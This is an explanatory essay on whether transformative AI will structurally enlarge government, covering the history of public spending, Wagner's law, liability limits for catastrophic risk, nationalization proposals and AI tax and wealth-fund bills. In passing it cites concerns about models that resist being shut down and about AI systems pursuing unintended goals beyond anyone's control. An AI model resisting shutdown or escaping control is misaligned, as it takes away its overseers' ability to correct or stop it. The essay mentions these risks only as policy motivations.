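# Will Transformative AI Structurally Increase the Size and Scope of Government?

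## What size and scope of government mean, and how both have grown since 1870

Governments of today's rich countries spent about 10% of national income around 1870 and spend 40% or more now. Much of the rise came while those countries industrialized. Many researchers expect artificial intelligence to change economies on a scale similar to industrialization, which raises the question of whether it will also cause lasting growth in government.

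People arguing about that question often mix up its three parts: whether government will grow, whether it should grow, and what form the growth takes. The first is a forecast and the second is a judgment about benefits and costs, so a person may expect a larger state and regret it. As for form, a state can expand through its budget or through its rules and the property it owns.

### Terms

The size of government is public spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Public spending includes spending by national, regional and local government and by public social insurance. In 2025 it was 57.5% of GDP in France and 37.7% in the United States, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026). Revenue can also be used to measure size, but it falls well below spending when a government borrows heavily, as in the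 United States, where revenue in 2025 was only 30.9% of GDP.

Scope is the range of activities that government regulates, owns, provides or insures, whatever they cost the budget. A law requiring a regulator's approval before a new medicine can be sold widens scope considerably but adds little to spending. Efficient scope is the set of tasks for which the benefits of government action exceed its costs, including the costs of government failures. Most people would include flood defenses but not a state monopoly on bread.

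Much of the argument over the limits of efficient scope relies on two ideas from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbors' washing. A public good is something people can enjoy without paying for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others; national defense is the usual example. Neither idea settles how much government should do. In *The Size of Government*, a survey of 150 years of public spending, Afonso, Schuknecht and Tanzi (2020) observe that most economists want government to provide defense, courts and policing, but that theory does not clearly establish how much. There is more disagreement over schooling and health care, which governments finance partly for fairness.

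An increase in government is structural if it lasts and results from how the economy works, as when an ageing population raises pension spending. A temporary increase comes from a crisis or from one administration. According to the IMF, average government spending in advanced economies jumped from 38.4% of GDP in 2019 to 46.1% in 2020, during the pandemic, then fell to 40.1% by 2022. In 2025 it was 40.7%, about two points above its 2019 level. Most of the jump was temporary, but too few years have passed to tell whether the rest will last.

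Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Systems that could do most office and laboratory work more cheaply than people would qualify if firms used them for that work, but a better search engine would not.

### What the spending share leaves out

The spending share is very useful because statisticians can compute it for many countries over many decades, but it is a poor guide to the scope of government. Governments in advanced countries spend only 0.7% of GDP on environmental protection, for example. Afonso and colleagues find this unsurprising, because governments pursue environmental protection mainly through regulation and taxation. If the law requires a power company to spend a billion dollars on filters, the cost appears in the company's accounts, whereas public spending would rise by a billion dollars if the government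 bought the filters itself.

Spending statistics can also miss state ownership. Most of them cover "general government", which includes ministries, local authorities and social security funds but normally excludes state-owned companies that sell what they produce. A country could nationalize its railways, or its largest AI developer, and its spending share might look much the same once it had paid for the purchase. Coverage varies by country. The IMF's figures for Venezuela include the state oil company, and those for Mexico cover the whole public sector.

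When a government guarantees a loan, it spends little or nothing at first. If the borrower repays, the guarantee may never appear in spending figures, although taxpayers carried the risk throughout. Explicit or implicit promises to support banks are similar, and they can require enormous spending when they fall due. Afonso and colleagues report that Ireland and Greece each spent more than 30% of GDP on recapitalizing banks in the global financial crisis.

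Tax breaks also hide government activity. A government that wants to help parents with childcare can send a family $1,000 or cut its tax bill by $1,000. Both options leave the family equally well off and have the same effect on the budget deficit, but only the payment counts as spending. The United States makes heavy use of such "tax expenditures" alongside programs restricted to the poor, and Afonso and colleagues note that this combination lowers both taxes and spending. Some of the gap in measured size between American and European governments therefore comes from how support is recorded.

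The ratio can also change because GDP changes, without any government decision. In the second quarter of 2026, euro-area governments collected about €21 billion more than in the previous quarter. Their revenue still fell from 46.9% to 46.8% of GDP because GDP grew faster, according to *Seasonally adjusted government deficit at 3.3% of GDP in the euro area* (2026) from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Ireland is an extreme case because the profits of foreign companies inflate its GDP. Its government spent 26.1% of GDP in 2017 but 32.9% of gross national product, which excludes profits belonging to foreigners.

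### Purchases and transfers

Economists distinguish government purchases, such as teachers' pay and roads, from transfers, such as pensions and cash benefits. Purchases use labor and materials for a purpose the government has chosen, while transfers move money between households and let the recipients decide what to buy. GDP includes purchases but not transfers. So the French figure of 57.5% does not mean that the state produces or buys more than half of French output, and total public spending could in principle exceed 100% of GDP.

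Transfers account for nearly all of the difference in size between governments in rich countries and those elsewhere. According to averages from Afonso and colleagues for about 2018, advanced countries spent 16.7% of GDP on public consumption (public employees' wages and day-to-day goods and services), while emerging and developing countries spent 16.9%. Public investment was also close, at 3.3% and 3.1%. But advanced countries spent 21.4% of GDP on transfers, compared with 9.9% in the others.

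The distinction between size and scope matters for any forecast about AI. A government that taxed AI companies heavily and sent the proceeds to every household would become very large by the usual measure while deciding little about what the economy produced. Licensing every powerful AI model could give a government a great deal of control but would add very little to its budget.

### The spending record

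The table shows general government spending as a percentage of GDP. The figures up to 2000 come from Afonso and colleagues, who build on data that Tanzi and Schuknecht compiled for an earlier book. The 2025 figures come from the IMF. The bottom row is a simple average of the eleven countries with a figure at every date: the six in the table plus Australia, Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

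| | c. 1870 | c. 1913 | c. 1937 | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 46.3 | 51.4 | 57.5 |
| Germany | 10.0 | 14.8 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 50.5 |
| Japan | 8.8 | 8.3 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 36.9 |
| Sweden | 5.7 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 49.4 |
| United Kingdom | 9.4 | 12.7 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 47.6 | 35.4 | 43.6 |
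| United States | 7.3 | 7.5 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 37.7 |
| Average of eleven | 11.1 | 13.1 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |

The older numbers are rough. The Dutch figures up to 1937, for instance, cover only central government. The IMF's historical database, Public Finances in Modern History, reaches back to 1800, but its coverage also switches between central and general government depending on the country and year, according to Our World in Data's *Government spending as share of GDP* (2026), which republishes the data.

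The table also has a break before the last column, where the source changes from Afonso and colleagues to the IMF. For 2017, which both cover, Afonso and colleagues put US spending at 37.8% of GDP and the IMF puts it at 35.2%. For Japan the figures are 39.2% and 35.9%, so the decline in Japanese spending after 2000 in the table may be an artifact of the change in source. In the IMF series, Japanese spending rose by a percentage point between 2017 and 2025. The gap is smaller for the eleven countries together, at 43.6% against 42.8%.

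Any explanation of why government grew must account for three features of this record. One such explanation is Wagner's law, the nineteenth-century claim by the German economist Adolph Wagner that state activity grows faster than the economy as countries industrialize.

The share grew very little before the First World War. The eleven-country average rose by two points in more than four decades. Sweden's share nearly doubled from a tiny base, but the American share barely changed between 1870 and 1913, while the United States became the world's largest industrial economy, and the Japanese, Swiss and Australian shares fell. The evidence for the decades before 1870 is thinner because public accounts survive for fewer countries, but Afonso and colleagues date any significant development of the state's spending role to the past 150 years.

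Government spending grew rapidly from about 1914 to 1980. *The Growth of Government and the Reform of the State in Industrial Countries*, an IMF paper on the past century of public spending, dates the start of this growth to the First World War and finds that it accelerated after 1960. By about 1920, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom were each spending a quarter of GDP or more. The growth was uneven. As a share of GDP, German and Japanese spending was lower in 1960 than in 1937, and the average across countries rose by less than five percentage points between those years. The average then rose by 15 points from 1960 to 1980. In 1980, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden all spent more than half of GDP.

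The average rose by about three quarters of a percentage point a year in the 1960s and 1970s. Since 1980 it has risen by less than a tenth of a point a year, roughly the same pace as in the decades before 1914.

Transfers and other social programs dominate the story after 1960, but the timing needs some care. The usual long-run series is social spending, which covers pensions, family and unemployment benefits, long-term care and public health care. It is not quite the same as transfers, since governments buy much of the health care themselves. The country figures in Afonso and colleagues allow a split for the eleven countries, with social spending for 2016 set against total spending for 2017:

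| % of GDP, average of eleven | 1960 | 1980 | 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social spending | 9.6 | 17.4 | 24.1 |
| All other spending | 19.0 | 26.3 | 19.5 |

Social spending accounted for only about half of the increase in government spending between 1960 and 1980. Other spending, which includes schools, defense, infrastructure, subsidies and interest on debt, grew almost as much. After 1980, social spending rose by several more percentage points of GDP, while other spending fell by about the same amount. Nearly all of the net growth since 1960 was therefore in social spending, and these governments spend about the same share of GDP on everything else as they did then. Most of the growth in social spending went to pensions and health care. In the wider group of countries that Afonso and colleagues follow, public pensions rose from 4.5% of GDP in 1960 to 9.4% in 2014–15, and public health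 spending rose from 2.4% to 7%.

The average has been flat since 1980, but individual countries have changed considerably. Sweden's share fell by more than ten points and France's rose by more than ten. Britain's fell by twelve points in twenty years and then regained eight. The ranking has also changed since around 1870, when Australia and Switzerland had the biggest governments of the eleven and Sweden had the smallest. By 2025, Switzerland had the smallest. Falling interest payments also offset some of the growth in other spending. Between 2000 and 2017, total spending in the wider group rose by about one point of GDP, but Afonso and colleagues calculate that spending excluding interest rose by three.

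Government spending has recently risen slightly as a share of GDP. In the euro area, it rose from 49.2% in 2023 to 49.8% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026). Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average was 42.6% in 2023, and OECD's *General government expenditures* finds that most members spent a larger share than in 2019. Even when the share is steady, government spending rises as the economy grows. OECD governments spent an average of $22,800 per person in 2023, adjusted for price differences between countries, which was $4,382 more than in 2019.

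### The record on scope

Scope is harder to measure than spending, and the two did not grow at the same pace. Afonso and colleagues recount that, from the second half of the nineteenth century, governments began to regulate monopolies, limit working hours and child labor, set workplace safety standards, make school attendance compulsory and set up pension schemes. Much of this started while the spending share was hardly changing, so judging government's growth by budgets alone would date its start too late. After the Second World War, governments also began to manage recessions, support people unable to earn, deliberately redistribute income and write a growing number of rules on externalities such as pollution.

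One common measure of regulation is the length of the Code of Federal Regulations, which compiles the rules that US federal agencies have in force. The Code had roughly 10,000 pages in 1950, about 100,000 in 1980 and more than 180,000 by the late 2010s. If page count is a reasonable guide, the scope of government kept growing after 1980, even though the American spending share had largely leveled off.

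The page count of the Code of Federal Regulations may be a poor measure of how much the government regulates. A one-line ban can close an industry, and a long rule may consist mostly of exemptions. Loosening a rule can also take as much text as tightening it. The Code kept growing in the late 1970s and early 1980s even as the United States gave up federal control of airline fares and routes, a real cut in scope. Some researchers instead count binding words such as "shall" and "must". This excludes some padding but counts an order to keep a file the same as an order to shut a plant. Both methods omit state and local rules, including the zoning codes that decide what people may build, and neither measures enforcement.

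## The case that AI enlarges the useful role of government

Adolph Wagner published the first version of his law in 1863, in a study of the Austrian budget, and was still revising it in 1911, in the text that *Wagner's Law* translates into English. Most of his reasons for thinking that an industrial economy needs more government also apply to AI. They support the claim that new technology widens the efficient scope of government by creating problems that people cannot easily settle by private agreement.

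### Wagner's reasons

Wagner's argument began with population density. In a village where most families grew their own food, people had few dealings with strangers and few ways to injure them. Railways, factories and crowded cities increased both. He expected states to respond with more law, policing and administration, and to rely more on preventing harm than on punishing it afterward.

Wagner also expected richer societies to want more culture and welfare, including schools, public health and some redistribution of income. Once people had met their basic needs, they would spend more of any extra income on these things, and he thought the state was often the best provider.

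The new undertakings were also large. A railway needed more capital than private investors could easily raise, and whoever built it might have no competitor. Wagner thought that large private companies tended to run such businesses badly or exploit their monopolies, and he favored public ownership of many of them. *Three Extracts on Public Finance* (1958), a translation of parts of his work, separates the state's "commercial" activities, such as railways, from those it funds by compulsion, chiefly through taxes. His law covered both, but modern spending statistics mostly leave out the commercial activities.

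Wagner favored the larger state that he predicted. He taught in Berlin for 46 years, training two generations of senior Prussian civil servants, and the encyclopedia entry *Wagner, Adolf* presents him as a leading representative of "state socialism". Later critics accepted the trend he described but objected that he never showed that industrialization caused it.

### The same reasons applied to AI

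In modern terms, Wagner's point about density is about externalities. The usual objection to government action on externalities is that the people involved can bargain. A factory owner and a neighbor bothered by the smoke can agree on a payment or a taller chimney. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such deals would make regulation unnecessary if property rights were clear and there were no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing agreements.

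With AI, the costs of bargaining could be prohibitive. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital has no contract with the model's developer and did not know beforehand that it would be the victim. If someone uses a model to help make a dangerous virus, the potential victims include nearly everyone alive. The same is true of loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. No developer can negotiate with eight billion people, and each of them would have good reason to let others pay for the safeguards.

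Support for displaced workers is the modern counterpart of Wagner's welfare heading. A translator might like to buy insurance against translation disappearing as a job, but insurers would struggle to sell it, because the claims would all arrive at about the same time and the people most at risk would be the keenest buyers. Employers also hesitate to pay for general training, because a trained worker can leave. Governments have dealt with these problems before. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, writes in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that industry's need for educated workers led to a revolution in public schooling.

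Wagner's concern about large undertakings applies to AI as a concern about market power, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models. How justified that concern is depends on how competitive the industry is. Security also fits Wagner's scheme, because defense against AI-assisted attacks is largely a public good. A program that finds and repairs flaws in widely used software protects even people who paid nothing toward it.

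The argument about catastrophic harm is the strongest of these, because no realistic fall in transaction costs would let a developer bargain with everyone it endangers. The case for helping displaced workers rests partly on the lack of insurance against job loss and partly on a judgment about fairness that economics cannot settle.

### A disaster larger than the firm

A regulator might not be needed to prevent harm to outsiders if courts made the firm pay afterward. A firm that expected to pay for every injury would have reason to prevent all those worth preventing. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other property. Economists call a firm that cannot cover the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

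Suppose an AI developer has assets of $500 billion, and its systems have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, just under a tenth of the world's annual output. The firm could cut that chance to 0.05% by spending $2 billion a year on safeguards. This would prevent one disaster every 2,000 years on average.

| | Loss in a disaster | Expected saving per year | Cost of safeguards per year |
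|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| The firm | $0.5 trillion | $0.25 billion | $2 billion |

The safeguards would bring society a net gain of $3 billion a year, but the firm would lose $1.75 billion a year, so it does not adopt them. It would need $4 trillion in assets before the safeguards paid for themselves.

The firm's interests conflict with society's only because the disaster would cost more than the firm is worth. If the worst possible accident cost $400 billion, the firm would bear the whole loss and its interests would match society's. The example therefore supports rules against catastrophes but gives little support to rules against ordinary harms that a large company can pay for.

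It also assumes that managers care only about shareholders' money. Managers have families and reputations, and some would buy the safeguards anyway, but competition limits how much their good intentions can achieve because less careful rivals would avoid the cost. Another assumption is that courts would hold the firm responsible and collect everything it owned. If the victims could not prove which model an attacker had used, the safeguards would save the firm even less than $0.25 billion.

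The assumption that everyone knows the odds is harder to defend. Nobody can measure a yearly risk of 0.1% from a technology this new, let alone confirm that a safeguard has halved it. A regulator would not know the odds either and might order $2 billion of precautions that achieved nothing. Even if the precautions worked, a rule that cost more than $3 billion a year in delays and paperwork would leave society worse off.

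Finally, the example treats society as a single body, but the disaster might hit the whole world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it suffered a quarter of the damage, the safeguards would save Americans $1.25 billion a year in expectation, which is less than they cost. An American government that counted only losses at home would make the same choice as the firm. For global risks, then, the argument supports agreements between governments as well as national regulation.

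If a government did require the safeguards, its scope would grow but its size would hardly change.

### Conservative, centrist and left-wing versions

People who disagree on most other issues accept some version of this argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes a conservative case for it in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026). Thayer argues that conservatives have always legislated to protect families, wages and national security, and that the market will not correct AI's harms on its own. These harms include chatbots that endanger children, models that resist being shut down, and a few politically biased companies with influence over public debate. Thayer wants targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, and rejects "heavy-handed regulation".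 A child harmed by a chatbot is the company's own user, so that part of the case rests on consumer protection rather than externalities.

Centrists tend to look back to the reforms of the industrial era. Jennifer Burns, a Stanford historian writing for the Niskanen Center, describes the roughly 60 years from the completion of the transcontinental railroad in 1869 to the New Deal of the 1930s. In that time, courts worked out who was liable for railroad deaths, states experimented with workplace rules, and the federal government eventually wrote some of those rules into national law. Burns argues that the reformers preserved the core of capitalism while protecting society from its effects, and she hopes for a similar politics today.

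Wheeler draws the narrower lesson that governments should regulate a technology's effects and not the technology itself. With railroads, for example, they regulated rates and worker safety, not tracks and switches. He adds that AI will have too many uses for a single agency to oversee, and that every level of government will need to take part. That would greatly increase the scope of government. But Wheeler was writing when he could still describe progress toward human-like AI as slow, and his advice is poorly suited to the risk of losing control of an AI system, because that danger lies in the system itself.

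*Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth*, an HKS Student Review essay on how policymakers coped with earlier booms, gives a market-leaning reading of the same history. It credits policymakers with standard time, metric units and national accounts, which made industrial growth manageable without restraining it. Shared standards are a public good and cost very little. The essay omits the factory laws and limits on working hours that governments adopted in the same period.

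On the left, several writers want public ownership. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. When some readers took this as a proposal to rescue the companies, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the state should seize them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, base their argument on the companies' finances in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that the leading models are close to interchangeable and that free rivals are only months behind, so the developers may never earn back their investment.

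That is nearly the opposite of the monopoly argument. A company whose product is a commodity cannot charge monopoly prices, so a supporter of public ownership has to choose between the two complaints or explain how one problem might lead to the other. For instance, if most developers failed, the survivor could gain a monopoly.

### The national-security version

Other arguments for a large government role do not rely on distrust of markets. Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* predicted that machine learning would destabilize economies and militaries and force governments to act. In 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* called for a government effort on the scale of the atomic bomb project, arguing that ordinary rulemaking was too slow.

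The best-known version came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected the government to work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he allowed that it might take them over outright.

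Aschenbrenner gave several reasons why "no startup can handle superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people. He argued that a private company could not keep Chinese spies from stealing its models, because adequate protection would require intelligence agencies, vetted staff and guarded data centers. He also thought that no chief executive should have sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon in existence. Elected governments already control armies, and he trusted courts, constitutions and long-standing norms more than the improvised boards of AI companies. In his view, competition would also tempt developers to skip safety work, whereas a single project with a lead over its rivals could slow down. Finally, he argued that only a government could negotiate and enforce limits on the spread of the technology.

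Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a forecast, not a recommendation, although he also called the project the only sane option. He was not confident that the government would run it well. He pointed out that early in atomic research, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000, after months of delay.

Others soon took up the idea. A commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) used a year of work and more than 100 interviews to describe how such an effort could succeed or fail. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposed seven safeguards that a government-run project would need, which implies that government control alone would not make the work safe.

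Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an assessment of his record, most of his predictions about computing and energy had come true or were on course by May 2026. But the developers had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the United States had loosened its controls on chip exports. His deadline has not passed, so the forecast could still come true.

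Federal agencies have committed just over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in 278 projects rather than trying to build a frontier model (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, up from $1.8 billion a year earlier. Together these sums are still less than a tenth of one percent of US GDP.

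Government control of AI has grown faster than government spending. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense, to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its models. It then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* A judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government on March 26, according to *AI #162*. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, and the company responded by disabling them for everyone. Officials gave Anthropic no specific details of their security concern, according to a Reuters story quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the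 restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). He uses "super intelligence" as a new term for AI in general (Croxton 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*).

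These events fit the prediction in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would extend its control over AI developers step by step. The essay also argued that a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic. The events suggest a weakness in Aschenbrenner's reasoning too. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet private companies produce most of all three, so military importance alone does not bring an industry under state direction. Nuclear weapons were also easier to monopolize than AI, because they require rare materials that governments can guard, while a thief can copy a model's files. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

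### Cowen's reply

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", a Free Press column of March 15, 2026, that the government should neither slow AI development nor nationalize it. He accepts that AI is becoming a weapon and that the United States is in a race, and he concludes that either policy would give away the American lead.

TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes his case, which rests on what governments are good at. The Manhattan Project succeeded under central direction, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more dominant. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with advanced software. Jhallard adds that much of an AI developer's productivity comes from know-how in its employees' heads, which a government cannot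 seize.

These points are strong objections to Ackerman's proposal but weaker ones to Aschenbrenner's, in which the researchers could stay with private contractors and keep their salaries. Cowen wants the military to procure carefully from private firms, so he and Aschenbrenner are closer on how to organize the work than the word "nationalization" suggests.

They differ more over whom to fear. Aschenbrenner worries about chief executives with the power to overthrow a government. In the column's closing passage, posted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen says the biggest risk is that "the government with the most powerful AI systems becomes the bad guy itself". He gives the Vietnam War as an example of the harm the United States can do abroad, and recommends some of the old anti-war movement's suspicion of the state. Aschenbrenner relies on the American constitutional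 system to check abuse of power, but that system did not keep the country out of Vietnam, and foreigners have no vote in it.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* objects to the security case from the left. It argues that talk of a race with China wins American AI companies the backing of their own government and perhaps of others. On this view, a larger government role could strengthen the companies it was supposed to restrain.

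### From what government could do to what it will do

When a market fails, government could improve on the private outcome, but it may not try, or it may try and fail. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and complains that the US government has resisted state initiatives and left the matter to Congress. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced the order and an agreement with the industry in September 2026, the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

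Government action can also make things worse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compares AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996 and asks what would have happened if Washington had invested in Yahoo or MySpace as its chosen champion. Interventions can be hard to judge, too. The order restricting Anthropic's models may have prevented a serious harm, or it may have shut down a valuable product for more than two weeks over a mistake. Outsiders could not tell which without knowing the reason for the order.

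Even a sound case for government action may take decades to have an effect. The era of reform that Burns describes began in 1869, but American public spending was about the same share of GDP in 1913 as in 1870. Burns hopes that politics will move faster this time because technology is moving faster.

Government also expands for reasons other than market failure. The Italian economist F. S. Nitti surveyed the growth of public spending in the late nineteenth century and listed public works for steam and electricity among its chief causes, much as Wagner would have done. He also listed rising public debts and ordinary people's growing participation in public affairs.

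## The case for taxing AI's gains and owning part of the industry

Much of the American left starts from the question of who is entitled to the money AI makes, rather than from market failure. Progressives argue that the public supplied much of what AI depends on, so it should receive a large share of the returns and have a say in how companies use the technology. They have proposed taxes, public shareholdings and a government-built AI model. Under President Trump, the government has also been taking stakes in private companies, so public ownership now has supporters in both parties.

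### What the public put in

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office lists three public contributions to AI: human creativity trained the models, taxpayers funded the research behind them, and the data centers stand on American land. Senator Bernie Sanders similarly argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", and he wants the public to be able to slow it down as well as profit from it.

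Both senators also worry about concentration. *Why We Need to Tax AI* (Warren, 2026) cites tech executives' warnings that AI could create a "permanent underclass".

The arguments about contributions support different remedies. If AI companies took writers' work without paying, they owe the writers, but an equal payment to every American would give a plumber as much as a novelist. If AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, Americans have no better claim to the proceeds than Nigerians do. Public research is a firmer basis for a national claim, but it also contributed to drugs, aircraft and the internet, and governments usually collect their return on those through ordinary taxes.

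Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that ordinary taxes are failing to collect revenue from AI's gains. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profits and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The companies will probably pay some of that tax later, because one of the breaks he criticizes lets them deduct the cost of equipment early.

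The argument about concentration is stronger because it does not depend on who contributed what. Someone who thinks the AI companies earned every dollar could still object to a few owners receiving much of a country's income.

### Taxes on AI

Many of the 34 taxes on Ramzanali's list, including Warren's energy tax, would raise money even from companies that make losses. Warren proposes "a reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers" alongside higher taxes on wealthy people and corporations, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*. An energy tax is easy to collect because data centers already have electricity meters. It would also reward companies for using less power, or for building in another country.

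A bill in Congress would instead tax tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, creating jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. A token tax follows the use of AI more closely than an energy tax. But a flat rate would tax a token from a small, cheap model as much as one from the best model, and nobody would count the tokens that people generate with free models on their own computers.

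Companies would pass part of either tax on to customers, including schools and hospitals, so neither tax is well aimed at the fortunes Warren worries about. This gives her a reason to pair the energy tax with taxes on wealth.

New taxes make the government larger by the usual measure if it spends the proceeds. But they might only replace lost revenue and keep it the same size. Ramzanali notes that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, so revenue could fall if AI replaced workers.

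### Sanders's fund

Sanders would rather tax the companies' stock. On June 18, 2026, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). It covers any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them. For Amazon or Alphabet, that would mean an enormous break-up. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the tax would probably reach well beyond the industry's leading firms.

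Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Shareholders would keep their shares and the company would pay no cash, but someone who had owned 10% of the company would now own 5%.

The bill would also require a company to issue one share to the fund for every share it later sold to investors or gave to an employee. This rule could do a lot of damage. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a project. The table shows what each group's holding would be worth, in billions of dollars, depending on the value of the finished project.

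| | Before | Project worth $12 billion | Project worth $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 50 | 56 | 60 |
| New investors | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Existing private owners | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Whole company | 100 | 112 | 120 |

A project that costs $10 billion and is worth $12 billion is normally a good investment. Here the private owners would lose $4 billion, because the fund takes half of the value and pays none of the cost. They would gain only from projects worth more than twice their cost.

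If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, the private owners would be $1 billion better off. The rule would therefore push AI companies toward debt, which would make them more fragile in a downturn. Congress could fix this by exempting shares sold for cash, so the objection applies to the drafting of S. 4825, not to public ownership in general.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Congress could appropriate 5% of the fund's value each year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. It could also spend the money on health care, education or housing.

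The source of the cash is less clear. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make payments, but large technology companies usually pay out far less than 5% of their value in dividends, and many start-ups pay none. So the fund would have to sell shares, press companies for bigger dividends or rely on the Treasury to borrow.

Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the payments would shrink, and people who had come to rely on them might expect Congress to make up the difference. The annual payment from Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

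A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would appoint its members, with Senate approval, from lists that congressional leaders supplied, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. Because the fund would receive half of every class of share, founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

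The fund's directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it cost the company money, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

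### OpenAI's offer and a public model

Some AI companies also want the public to own part of the industry, though a much smaller part. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. In July, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its equity. Anthropic has also proposed a sovereign wealth fund, according to Sanders's bill, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported in June that the company was not taking part in the share-donation plan.

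A 5% stake in the companies that Sanders wants to tax would be worth about $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $100. Altman's group of companies would probably be smaller, and so would the payment. The payments would do little about inequality unless the companies became many times more valuable, which their founders expect. Giving away 5% might also be a cheap way for a company to protect itself from a possible 50% levy.

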